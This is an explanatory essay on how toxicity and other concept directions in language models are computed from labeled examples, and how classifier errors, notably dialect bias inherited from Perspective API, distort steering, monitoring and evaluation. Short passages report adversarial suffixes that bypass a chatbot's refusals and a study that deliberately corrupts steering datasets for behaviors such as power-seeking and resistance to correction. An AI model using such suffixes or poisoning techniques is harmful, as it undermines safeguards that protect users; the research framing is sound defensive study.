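# How concept directions in language models inherit the errors of the classifiers that label them

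## How labeled examples become a direction inside a model

A concept direction is a vector that represents some property of text, such as toxicity or truthfulness, inside a language model. The model turns text into long lists of numbers before it produces any words, and many properties of the text are reflected in those numbers. To find a direction for toxicity, researchers collect texts labeled "toxic" or "non-toxic", run them through the model, and look for the direction that separates the two groups. They can then use it to monitor the model, to change its behavior while it runs, or to remove the concept from its internal numbers. The labels may come from paid crowd workers, a classifier, another language model, or the dataset each text belongs to. If the labels contain systematic errors, the direction can carry those errors into all of these uses.

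Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, was for years the usual measure of toxicity in research. It learned from crowd workers who rated texts without any information about the writer. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reported that it gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. The second sentence is an ordinary way to say the same thing in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak.

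Suppose a researcher wants a chatbot to be less toxic. The researcher scores a few thousand tweets with a classifier of this kind and labels those above a cutoff as toxic, including the harmless sentence above. The researcher then computes a toxicity direction from the two groups and pushes the model away from that direction whenever it writes, so the harmless sentence helps define what the model should avoid.

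This case is a composite of parts that are all in current use. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, computed toxicity directions from labeled online comments released by Jigsaw and used them to push two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, away from toxicity. At a steering strength of 3, which is a push three times as long as the computed direction, the simplest version of the method removed 76–85% of the toxicity, as scored by the public classifier toxic-bert. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran the same classifier on tweets and got a mean toxicity score of 0.279 for 10,000 in AAE and 0.148 for 10,000 in standard American English. Ghimire used a model to sort the tweets by dialect and had no human ratings of their content, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in what people wrote, but it is in the same direction as the 2019 result.

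### Hidden states and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers. After each layer, the model holds one vector per token, called the hidden state. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it as the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. Because the layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, the hidden state at the last token can reflect the whole text.

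A hidden state in a model of this size has several thousand entries, so we can picture each text as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The idea behind concept directions is that a concept such as toxicity corresponds to a straight line in that space, and that moving a point along the line makes the text register as more or less toxic, depending on which way it moves. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) treat this as an assumption of early work and note that a model might instead encode a concept along a curved surface.

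Dialect seems to have a direction too. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) computes it by pairing AAE inputs with standard-English counterparts, subtracting one hidden state from the other in each pair, and averaging the differences. It then adds the resulting vector back into the model to counteract the model's bias toward standard English. So the same space holds information about both dialect and toxicity, and the two directions need not be at right angles.

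### Two ways to find a direction

The simpler method is the difference of means. Write μ₁ for the average hidden state of the texts with the label "toxic" and μ₀ for the average of the rest. The direction is

v = μ₁ − μ₀

Every text counts equally toward its group's average, whether its label is right or wrong.

The other usual method is a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state. In its most common form, logistic regression, it computes

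p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and w·h means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Training adjusts w and b to make −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] as small as possible on average, with y equal to 1 for a toxic label and 0 otherwise. The researcher then takes w as the direction. The formula rewards agreement with the labels; harm appears nowhere in it.

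*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for harmful behavior in the reasoning that models write out before answering, applies both methods to the same hidden states. For each behavior, it uses all the other behaviors in the collection as negative examples. A direction always describes a contrast between positive and negative examples, so changing the negative examples changes the direction for the same behavior.

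The two methods generally give different vectors, and a small invented example shows why. Suppose hidden states had only two entries, and that toxic texts averaged 2 points higher on both. Suppose also that within each group the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second, which is noisier, a variance of 4, with no correlation between them. The difference of means is (2, 2). A good probe trusts the noisy entry less. The textbook solution, Fisher's linear discriminant, divides each difference by the variance and gives (2, 0.5). With several thousand correlated entries the division becomes multiplication by an inverse matrix:

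w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the covariance within the groups, which measures how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Logistic regression estimates the same direction when both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance.

Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions running from a discriminant of this kind to the plain difference of means and tested them in three models. Pushing harder along a direction disturbs more than the target concept, so they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed the model's behavior. The two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means. Their experiments did not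 cover toxicity, but the result is a reason for caution about the phrase "the toxicity direction", since one model and one set of labels can yield several such directions.

### Reading, steering and projecting out

To read a concept, a monitor computes the score

s = v·h

and raises an alarm above some threshold. The model itself runs as before.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state during generation:

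h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes toward the concept and a negative α pushes away from it. Makarov points the vector from toxic to non-toxic, so α = 1 moves every hidden state by one full difference of means. This basic version moves every token equally, whether or not the token is related to toxicity. The labeled set can be as small as two words, in which case whoever picks the words is the labeler. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early paper on the method, subtracted the hidden states for "hate" from those for "love" and used the result to lower Llama-3-8B's toxicity by 5%.

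Projection removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − [(v·h) / (v·v)] v

With v = (2, 2) and h = (3, 1), both v·h and v·v equal 8, so h′ = (1, −1), and the new score v·h′ is zero. Every text, whether an insult or a greeting, now scores zero on that direction. More elaborate erasure algorithms build on this step and depend on the labels in the same way. Erasing v also removes anything else that lies along it, not only the target concept.

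### Concept, labels and direction

When someone reports that steering "reduced toxicity", "toxicity" may refer to any of three things, which can easily differ: the target concept (some kind of harm to a reader), the labels that stand in for that harm, or the vector the researcher computed from those labels.

Labels can differ from the concept they are meant to capture, as they did for Perspective API. Its public definition of toxicity was a rude or disrespectful comment that was likely to make people leave a discussion. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), the instructions to annotators required only one of these two conditions. A rude remark that would drive nobody away could therefore be labeled toxic without meeting the definition.

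A direction can also fail to represent everything its labels cover. *DAPI* (2025) steered a model with a single toxicity vector whose training set contained many obscene and insulting texts but comparatively few threats or attacks on identity groups. Steering reduced obscenity and insults but not threats or identity attacks, so the vector mostly represented obscenity and insults.

Even flawless labels don't guarantee that a probe measures only the intended concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can put weight on features unrelated to the concept even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns probes that maximize the margin, the distance between the dividing line and the nearest examples. If an unrelated feature lines up with the labels for those examples,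 using it widens the margin, so the trained probe relies on it. High accuracy therefore doesn't establish what psychologists call construct validity, which means that a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, found that equally accurate probes can differ several-fold in how strongly they respond to a property that merely accompanies the concept.

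### From the user's examples to the model's own concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors, a forerunner of these methods, to explain image classifiers. To test whether stripes mattered to the classification "zebra", a user collected pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the activations the two sets produced inside the model. The vector perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary represented "striped". Kim and colleagues called the concepts "user-defined" and warned that any set of pictures, even a random one, will produce a vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, they repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and discarded concepts whose results were unstable. This check would miss a consistent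 flaw in the user's own examples, because those stay the same in every run.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave the field its name and applied the approach to a wide range of concepts in language models, including honesty and power-seeking. They mostly avoided explicit labels, and cited the lack of "annotation bias" as an advantage of unlabeled texts. But they still needed contrasting examples to find a harmfulness direction, so they took 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a set of test prompts for attacks on chatbots, and 64 benign ones from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. No annotator rated the instructions for the experiment, and each counted as harmful or benign based on the dataset it came from.

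The direction sorted new instructions with over 90% accuracy, even after the addition of text that tricks the model into complying. Zou and colleagues inferred from this that the model has "a consistent internal concept of harmfulness". They found further support by steering the chatbot Vicuna-13B. It refused only 16% of harmful instructions with an adversarial suffix attached; adding the direction raised that to 81%, while the share of benign instructions it followed fell from 98% to 92%. This is good evidence that the direction affects refusals, but much weaker evidence that it represents harm. AdvBench commands and ShareGPT conversations also differ in style, length and purpose, and a vector that picked up any of those differences could score well on a test set from the same two sources. The Center for AI Safety's web page on the work, *Representation Engineering*, has the heading "Reading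 the minds of LLMs". Wehner and colleagues are more careful to distinguish the vector that a researcher computes from the representation that the model uses.

When a platform filters posts with an outside classifier, anyone with access to the classifier can compare its scores for two versions of a sentence, as Sap and colleagues did. A blocked user can complain, and the platform can switch to another classifier. With steering, there is no blocked post to complain about, because the model writes something else, and seeing what it would have written requires running the unsteered model too. The vector is a few thousand numbers with no text attached. Describing it as "the model's concept of toxicity" makes a high score for a sentence in African American English look like a discovery about the model, when it may be an error inherited from Perspective API.

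Researchers can inspect a direction by sorting examples by their similarity to it. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector and found pinstripes at the top. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" vector, women in neckties ranked highest. They suggested this method for exposing bias in the examples used to create a vector, and it also works with sentences. Researchers will sometimes be unable to go back to the labeler, though. Perspective API's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Directions already computed from its scores will still work after that, but researchers won't be able to check how the service would have scored a doubtful sentence.

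## Who supplies the labels, and who scores the result

Many toxicity directions share a source, the online comments that crowd workers rated for Jigsaw. These ratings reach researchers in several forms that look like separate sources. Jigsaw released some of the rated comments directly, including the Civil Comments collection, which gives the fraction of raters who called each comment toxic. Researchers usually use a cutoff to turn that fraction into a yes-or-no label.

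Other researchers use the ratings indirectly, through a classifier. Jigsaw trained Perspective API on ratings of this kind. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on the comments from Jigsaw's three public competitions, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API*. Detoxify's documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

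RealToxicityPrompts is a standard test of whether language models produce toxic text. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) describes how the test was built. Its makers scored sentences from the web with Perspective and took 25,000 from each quarter of the range between 0 and 1. They then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation and scored the two separately. A prompt counts as toxic if its score is above 0.5. A researcher who uses these prompts as examples of toxicity is therefore relying on Perspective's labels for web text that Jigsaw's raters never saw.

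The cutoff is also easy to misread. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) that a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means the classifier is more certain that a text is toxic, not that the text is more severely toxic. That certainty is relative, because Jigsaw normalized the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, a far larger share than in ordinary writing.

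*Bye Bye Perspective API* surveys 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Of these, 83 tested Perspective itself, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data for language models, and 61 used it to evaluate language models. The remaining 18 were critiques. A single project can easily use Perspective, or the ratings behind it, more than once.

### One source in every role

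*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines what changes inside a model when training makes it less toxic. The model, GPT-2 medium, was small and already old at the time, but the experiment includes every step from labeling the data to scoring the result.

Lee and colleagues began with 561,808 comments that Jigsaw had released with toxic and non-toxic labels. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over all tokens in each comment and trained a linear probe on 90% of the comments. The probe classified 94% of the rest correctly, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common toxic comments were. If 90% were non-toxic, a probe that labeled every comment non-toxic would score 90%. They also looked up the words in the model's vocabulary closest to the probe's direction, and nearly all of the top words were obscenities and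 sexual insults.

Next they used the direction for steering. They gave the model 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text, and subtracted the probe vector from the last layer as the model generated text. The average Perspective score of the output fell from 0.453 to 0.245.

The same probe then helped produce training data. Lee and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia as prompts and generated two continuations for each. One was GPT-2's ordinary continuation. For the other, they used a technique called PPLM, which shifts the hidden states during writing so that an attached classifier, here the probe, becomes more confident that the text is toxic. This gave them 24,576 pairs. They trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which minimizes

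loss = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the probability the model being trained assigns to the nontoxic continuation, divided by the probability the original model assigned to it. N is the same ratio for the toxic continuation, σ is the logistic function, and the constant β sets the strength of the effect. The loss shrinks as the nontoxic continuation gains probability relative to the toxic one. A continuation counts as toxic here because the probe guided its generation. After training, the average Perspective score was 0.208.

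Jigsaw's labels defined the direction, the direction generated the toxic half of the training pairs, and Jigsaw's classifier scored the result on prompts from a test set that its scores had helped to build. In one of the paper's examples, the original model continued the prompt "Holy" with a swear word and "I'm so glad I got this book." The trained model wrote "cow, this is a great book!" The first version harmed nobody, but a scorer that reacts to profanity would count the change as a reduction in toxicity.

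A scorer's errors can reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose a scorer flags 100 continuations as abusive, but 30 of them are only cheerful swearing. Method A removes 30 of the abusive continuations and all 30 harmless ones. Method B removes 50 abusive ones and leaves the swearing alone. By the scorer's count, A removes 60 and B removes 50, although B removes more abuse. If the labels used to find a direction contain the same mistake as the scorer, the direction will tend to behave like method A and get a higher score as a result.

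None of this undermines the main purpose of Lee and colleagues' paper, which was to explain a mechanism. They also checked that the interventions left the model's general writing ability mostly intact. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to between 23 and 24. But that check measures fluency, and the only evidence that the model became less harmful is its scores from Perspective.

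*Bye Bye Perspective API* calls this "circular evaluation" and finds it in several of the field's most influential resources. Its review of how researchers used Perspective API establishes that circular evaluation occurs, but nobody has yet measured how much it inflates reported improvements.

### Labels and scorers in 2026

Recent steering papers use newer models and more elaborate directions, but several still take their labels from the same source. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) used RealToxicityPrompts and Civil Comments. The researchers built their directions with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They selected features that were active together in neighboring layers more often on toxic than on benign texts, then averaged those features' vectors within each layer. They used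 Detoxify to score the results.

They kept only the texts from RealToxicityPrompts that scored above 0.85 or below 0.10. Dropping the doubtful middle is a sensible way to reduce random error, but it doesn't remove the mistakes a classifier makes with high confidence. For example, Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% in 2019, so that sentence would pass the upper cutoff.

In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) also used RealToxicityPrompts, taking 5,000 prompts that scored at least 0.5 and 5,000 that scored below 0.2. They computed a difference of means and applied it only to entries of the hidden state that carried information about toxicity and looked toxic at that moment. They tested it on 500 other toxic prompts from the same set and scored the continuations with a classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model. They don't say what data the classifier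 was trained on, so it may or may not be another classifier related to Perspective.

Two other papers get their labels from language models. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write stories that express a concept or its opposite, and had another model judge the results. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) computes no direction but is included for contrast. Its model flagged and rewrote its own toxic sentences, then went through preference training on the pairs, as GPT-2 did in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The table also includes Makarov's experiment with Jigsaw comments and toxic-bert, one of the Detoxify models.

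| Work | Source of labels | Method | Scorer | Shared ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makarov | Jigsaw comments | Difference of means | toxic-bert | Yes, Jigsaw ratings on both sides |
| Saadatinia and colleagues | Perspective scores in RealToxicityPrompts; Civil Comments ratings | Averaged sparse-autoencoder features | Detoxify; gpt-5.4-mini in one analysis | Yes for Detoxify; no direct link for gpt-5.4-mini |
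| Fereidouni and colleagues | Perspective scores in RealToxicityPrompts | Difference of means, applied selectively | RoBERTa toxicity classifier | Unknown for the scorer; labels and test prompts share a source |
| Scherbakov and colleagues | Stories by Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-v4-flash | Difference of means | gpt-oss-120b | Language models in both roles, from different developers |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model's own judgments | Preference training, no direction | Perspective | No direct link |

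A result can still be right when the labels and the scorer share an origin. The drop in toxicity that Makarov reported may well include a large reduction in abuse. But the score doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing abuse and how much came from removing harmless text that the labels and the scorer both mark as toxic.

Using a scorer from a different source helps if its mistakes differ from those of the classifier that supplied the labels. Saadatinia and colleagues had another reason for using gpt-5.4-mini. A method can get a low toxicity score by making the model write gibberish, so they had gpt-5.4-mini rate both toxicity and fluency. They found that a simpler steering method achieved its largest toxicity reductions only where fluency dropped sharply. Detoxify's toxicity scores alone would not have shown the loss of fluency. Their experiment didn't test whether gpt-5.4-mini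 disagrees with Detoxify about harmless swearing.

### When people recheck the scores

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind directly tested whether lower toxicity scores mean less toxic text. They tried to make a language model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic in three ways: removing documents with high Perspective scores from its training data, filtering its outputs, and steering it with PPLM. For the output filter, they trained a separate classifier on Civil Comments instead of using Perspective, so that the same tool wouldn't both filter and score the outputs. Like Perspective, though, this classifier learned from crowd ratings of online comments.

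The methods worked extremely well by the automatic measure. When the original model generated 25 continuations of a toxic prompt, there was an 87% chance that at least one scored above 0.5. Combining all three methods reduced this to 8%. For non-toxic prompts, the chance fell from 44% to 1%.

The researchers then showed continuations to a pool of 49 annotators, with 300 samples for each version of the model and at least three ratings per sample. They included extra samples with high Perspective scores, because the detoxified models rarely produced any, and corrected for the oversampling when computing averages. On average, the versions with lower Perspective scores also seemed less toxic to the annotators, which is evidence that optimizing against a classifier can reduce toxicity that people notice.

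The agreement broke down among the high scores. After strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were not toxic according to the annotators. Texts that mentioned identity groups were especially common among these false alarms. In the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". (The filtering also made the models worse at predicting text in African American English.)

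Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 20% of a model's outputs are toxic, the classifier correctly flags 16% of all outputs and wrongly flags 0.8%, so about 95% of its flags are correct. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 0.5%, the same classifier correctly flags 0.4% of all outputs and wrongly flags about 1%, so about 29% of its flags are correct. The better detoxification works, the more of the remaining score comes from harmless texts wrongly flagged as toxic, and further improvement in the score may come mainly from removing harmless text.

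Current steering results are well into this range. Fereidouni and colleagues generated 5,000 continuations for each setting and reported that the toxicity rate of Gemma-3-4B fell from 6.52% (326 texts) to 0.48% (24 texts), compared with 3.52% (176 texts) for the method they were improving on. Someone could read the 24 flagged texts in a few minutes and find out how many are toxic. They would also need to read a sample of the unflagged texts to see what the classifier had missed.

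The DeepMind study is a limited check on the classifier. Its annotators worked from a lightly adapted version of Perspective's instructions, so they tested whether the classifier applied Jigsaw's idea of toxicity correctly, not whether that idea matches harm. They also disagreed considerably, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't prompt annotators to consider dialect or the reclaiming of slurs, reasoning that a language model has no identity that would entitle it to use such words.

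Earlier studies cut off each continuation after 20 tokens. The researchers also found that this could split a word and leave a fragment at the end, such as "ass", that set off the classifier. People and Perspective tended to agree more when the researchers used longer samples.

### Silent updates and the end of Perspective

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling its users, so the same text could later get a different label. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores dated from 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic. Of the roughly 25,000 full sentences that originally scored above 0.75, about 5,000 still did.

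The updates also changed comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had used Perspective to score 37 language models at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs, the measured share of toxic text changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Rescoring also lowered the average worst-case toxicity of a detoxification method published only months earlier, from 33.2% to 23.6% on identical text. Anyone who compared a new method's fresh scores with an older method's published ones could have mistaken the effect of Jigsaw's update for an improvement by the new method.

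A concept direction built from Perspective's toxicity labels therefore depends on when the text was scored. If the direction is a difference of means computed from the 2020 scores with a cutoff of 0.5, the toxic group includes thousands of prompts that the 2023 version would have labeled non-toxic. It isn't obvious which version is better, because retraining may have fixed some errors and introduced others, and Jigsaw published neither version numbers nor a full list of changes.

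Pozzobon and colleagues recommended rescoring all outputs whenever researchers compare methods. Nobody will be able to do this once Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and the Perspective API notice rules out direct help with moving to another tool. Researchers will still be able to recompute a direction from the fixed scores published with RealToxicityPrompts, but repeating the evaluation requires a working scorer because steering makes a model write new text. Lee and colleagues' figures of 0.453, 0.245 and 0.208 will remain comparable with one another, but no one will be able to add a comparable score for a fourth method.

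*Bye Bye Perspective API* provides Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, with identifiers that link each score to its text. The texts remain in the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available. Others can use the scores to study which sentences Perspective overrated, such as those in a particular dialect, but not why, because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were or how they reached their decisions. The researchers have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines before the service shuts down.

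### When language models write the labels

Jigsaw says in its notice that there is now less demand for a standalone toxicity tool because AI capabilities have advanced. Language models can sort some kinds of toxic text very well. Zhang and colleagues tested several on ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit toxicity that a language model had generated. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless sentences, while the version Meta had trained to follow instructions flagged 1%. Neither version missed a toxic sentence. A language model's labels therefore depend heavily on how its developer trained it, just as Perspective's depended on its raters.

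Scherbakov and colleagues went further and used no existing texts. For each of 1,036 concepts, they wrote a sentence or two contrasting the concept with an opposite, with some help from language models. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-v4-flash then wrote pairs of stories with the same characters and setting, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite. The models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each contrast, over two million in all, in five languages and ten genres, for about $500 in total. Each direction was the difference of means between the two sides. As a precedent for generating the examples, they cite persona vectors, a 2025 Anthropic method that uses automatically generated prompts to elicit opposing character traits.

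In this setup, a story counts as "warm" because someone asked a language model for a warm story. A third model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the prompts for the steering tests and graded the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the concept, addressed the prompt and read fluently. The best settings averaged between 1.18 and 1.27 on a combined score, also out of 2. This approach has clear advantages over scraping comments because the concept has a written definition, its opposite is explicit, and the paired stories hold the topic constant. But people never rated whether the stories or the steered answers were warm.

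The directions might only track vocabulary. A simple word-counting method could tell the two sides of a typical contrast apart with an AUROC of 0.986, which means a random story from the concept side outscored a random one from the other side 98.6% of the time. To test this, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral fillers for ten of the concepts. Eight of the ten directions barely changed, keeping a cosine of 0.94 or more with the original. (A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.) One, for utilitarian reasoning, dropped to 0.78. So for most of the concepts tested, the most distinctive words don't explain the direction.

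With so many concepts, some may not have distinct directions. In Qwen3-8B, the vectors for "warmth" and "empathy" have a cosine of 0.943 (about 19 degrees apart), while the median cosine between warmth and the other concepts is 0.163. To check whether such close neighbors differ, the researchers split each concept's stories in half and computed a vector from each half. The two vectors typically had a cosine above 0.99. In all three models they examined, every concept's distance to its nearest neighbor was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise.

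That is good evidence that the warmth and empathy vectors aren't two noisy measurements of the same thing. It is weaker evidence that the difference between the vectors matches the difference between warmth and empathy, because the same two models wrote both halves of the stories. If those models tend to make their warm characters more talkative than their empathetic ones, that pattern will appear in both halves and look like a stable part of the concept.

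Scherbakov and colleagues' data suggest that a concept's direction depends heavily on which model writes the stories. When they computed directions separately from each model's stories, the two directions for the same concept had a median cosine of 0.87 in Qwen3-8B, or an angle of about 30 degrees. That median covers all the concepts, and the cosine for warmth could be higher. Still, for a typical concept, changing the model that writes the stories turns the direction by more than the angle between "warmth" and "empathy". The change barely affects sorting accuracy, since directions from one model's stories separated the other model's stories with a median AUROC of 0.993.

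## How labeling errors change the direction

A simplified hidden state is enough to work out how a labeler's mistakes affect a concept direction. Suppose every text has two yes-or-no properties. Let z be 1 if the text is truly harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let g be 1 if the text is in African American English (AAE) and 0 if it is in another variety. Suppose also that the model's hidden state for the text is

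h = z c + g d + noise

Harm, the target concept, adds the vector c. Dialect adds the vector d, which is at right angles to c. Dialect is a nuisance attribute, meaning a property other than the target concept that may still be correlated with its labels. The noise covers everything else about the text.

A labeler now marks each text toxic or non-toxic. Assume that the noise averages zero and that, among texts with the same z and g, it has nothing to do with the label. The average of a yes-or-no property over a group is the share of the group that has it, so the average hidden state of the texts labeled toxic is

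μ₁ = (share harmful) c + (share AAE) d

The average for the texts labeled non-toxic, μ₀, has the same form with that group's shares. Subtracting gives the difference of means:

v = μ₁ − μ₀ = a c + b d

Here a is the difference in true-harm rates between the two labeled groups, and b is the difference in their dialect shares. If the labels are perfect, a = 1. If harm is also equally common in both dialects, b = 0 and the direction is exactly c.

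Real texts have far more than two properties. If the labeler also reacts to swearing, the noise becomes related to the label, and v gains a third term for swearing. A difference of means contains every property whose average differs between the two groups.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 texts, 20% are in African American English (AAE), and 10% of the texts in each dialect are harmful. The labeler catches 90% of the harmful texts in either dialect, but it wrongly flags 20% of harmless AAE texts and 5% of other harmless texts.

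| Texts | Number | Labeled toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, AAE | 200 | 180 |
| Harmful, other | 800 | 720 |
| Harmless, AAE | 1,800 | 360 |
| Harmless, other | 7,200 | 360 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,620 |

Of the 1,620 texts labeled toxic, 900 are harmful (55.6%). Of the 8,380 labeled non-toxic, 100 are harmful (1.2%). The difference between these two rates is a = 0.544. Texts in African American English (AAE) make up 540 of those labeled toxic (33.3%) and 1,460 of those labeled non-toxic (17.4%), a difference of b = 0.159.

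A monitor scores a text with v·h. Changing a text from harmless to harmful raises the score by a times the squared length of c, and changing its dialect to AAE raises it by b times the squared length of d. If c and d are equally long, the change in dialect raises the score 29% as much as the change to harmful does. If d is twice as long as c, it raises the score 117% as much, so a harmless text in AAE scores higher on average than a harmful text in another dialect.

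If the same 720 false positives are spread evenly, the labeler wrongly flags 8% of harmless texts in each dialect. The harm gap stays at 0.544, but AAE texts now make up 20% of both labeled groups, so b = 0. The direction points exactly along c, at a little over half its proper length. Evenly spread errors shorten the direction, while structured errors, whose rate depends on a nuisance attribute, also turn it. In the original example, the direction turns by 16 degrees, or by 30 degrees if d is twice as long as c.

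Shortening is easy to fix. To move a hidden state one full step away from harm, a researcher with the evenly mislabeled data would subtract 1.84 v, and ordinary tuning of the steering strength would find roughly that number. With the structured errors, the same push also subtracts 0.29 d. It moves the model almost a third of the way from AAE toward other varieties, and no choice of strength will remove that side effect. (Erasing v would likewise remove some information about dialect along with some about harm.)

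Collecting more texts from the same source with the same labeler would reduce random variation but wouldn't change the direction, because a and b are differences between shares. Balancing the dialects would make the problem worse here, because the labeler would produce more false positives on the extra AAE texts. If half of the 10,000 texts were in AAE and the labeler's error rates stayed the same, a would fall to 0.432 and b would rise to 0.209, so dialect would move the score 48% as far as harm does, instead of 29%.

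A dialect term can also appear without labeling errors. If 20% of the sampled AAE texts and 10% of the other texts were harmful, perfect labels would still give b = 0.152. A researcher can correct this by resampling so that harmful texts are equally common in both dialects, but that requires knowing which texts are harmful.

### Why a better fit to the labels can be worse

A linear probe starts from the same two gaps and weighs them differently. If c and d both have length 1, dividing each gap by its variance, as Fisher's linear discriminant does, gives

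w ∝ [a / (0.09 + n₁)] c + [b / (0.16 + n₂)] d

The values 0.09 and 0.16 are the variances of harm and dialect across all the texts (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.2 × 0.8), and n₁ and n₂ are the variances of the noise along c and d. When both noise variances are 0.1, dialect moves the probe's score 21% as far as harm does, somewhat better than the 29% for the difference of means. If n₁ increases to 1 while n₂ stays at 0.1, the probe's figure rises to 123%, and the figure for the difference of means stays at 29%.

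The probe is trained to predict the labels, so when it can't detect harm clearly, dialect helps it predict the labeler's decisions. This seems realistic because whether a sentence harms anyone can depend on who is speaking and to whom, while dialect often shows in several words of the same sentence.

Predicting the labels more accurately doesn't fix the problem, because the labels include the errors. Logistic regression gets the lowest loss when its predicted probabilities match how often the labeler flags each kind of text: 90% for harmful texts, 20% for harmless texts in African American English (AAE) and 5% for other harmless texts. A probe that gave all harmless texts the same probability would have a higher loss.

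Decodability, a probe's accuracy on held-out labels, can mislead in the same way. Suppose the 360 harmless AAE texts that the labeler wrongly flags all contain one particular word, and no other harmless text does. A probe that detected true harm perfectly would agree with 9,180 of the 10,000 labels (91.8%), while one that also flagged every text containing that word would agree with 9,540 (95.4%). A researcher who chose the probe with higher decodability would pick the one that reproduces these labeling errors.

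### Steering with corrupted examples

The same pattern appears in real models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted the examples used to compute steering vectors and measured the effects. They were partly studying sabotage, but a bad example changes the average of the examples in the same way whether it is malicious or accidental, so the results apply equally to honest mistakes.

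The experiments used three small open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B) and six behaviors from Anthropic's evaluation sets, including power-seeking, wealth-seeking and resistance to correction. Each behavior had 1,000 contrast pairs, in which one answer to a question shows the behavior and the other doesn't. The steering direction for each behavior was a difference of means computed from 800 pairs. It was tested on the other 200 by measuring how far steering moved the model's preference toward the answer that showed the behavior.

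Replacing some of the pairs with strings of random characters had little effect on steering. The vector's direction barely changed, though the vector became shorter.

Swapping the two answers in some pairs is closer to ordinary mislabeling. In theory, this should change only the vector's length. If a fraction e of the pairs are swapped, the vector v becomes (1 − e)v − ev = (1 − 2e)v, which is 60% of the original length when e is 20% and only 20% when e is 40%. Anderson and colleagues found that the vector did shrink a lot and turned only a little. Steering toward the intended behavior worked reasonably well until more than about 20% of the pairs were swapped. They note that a method that tuned its own steering strength would be almost unaffected by this kind of error.

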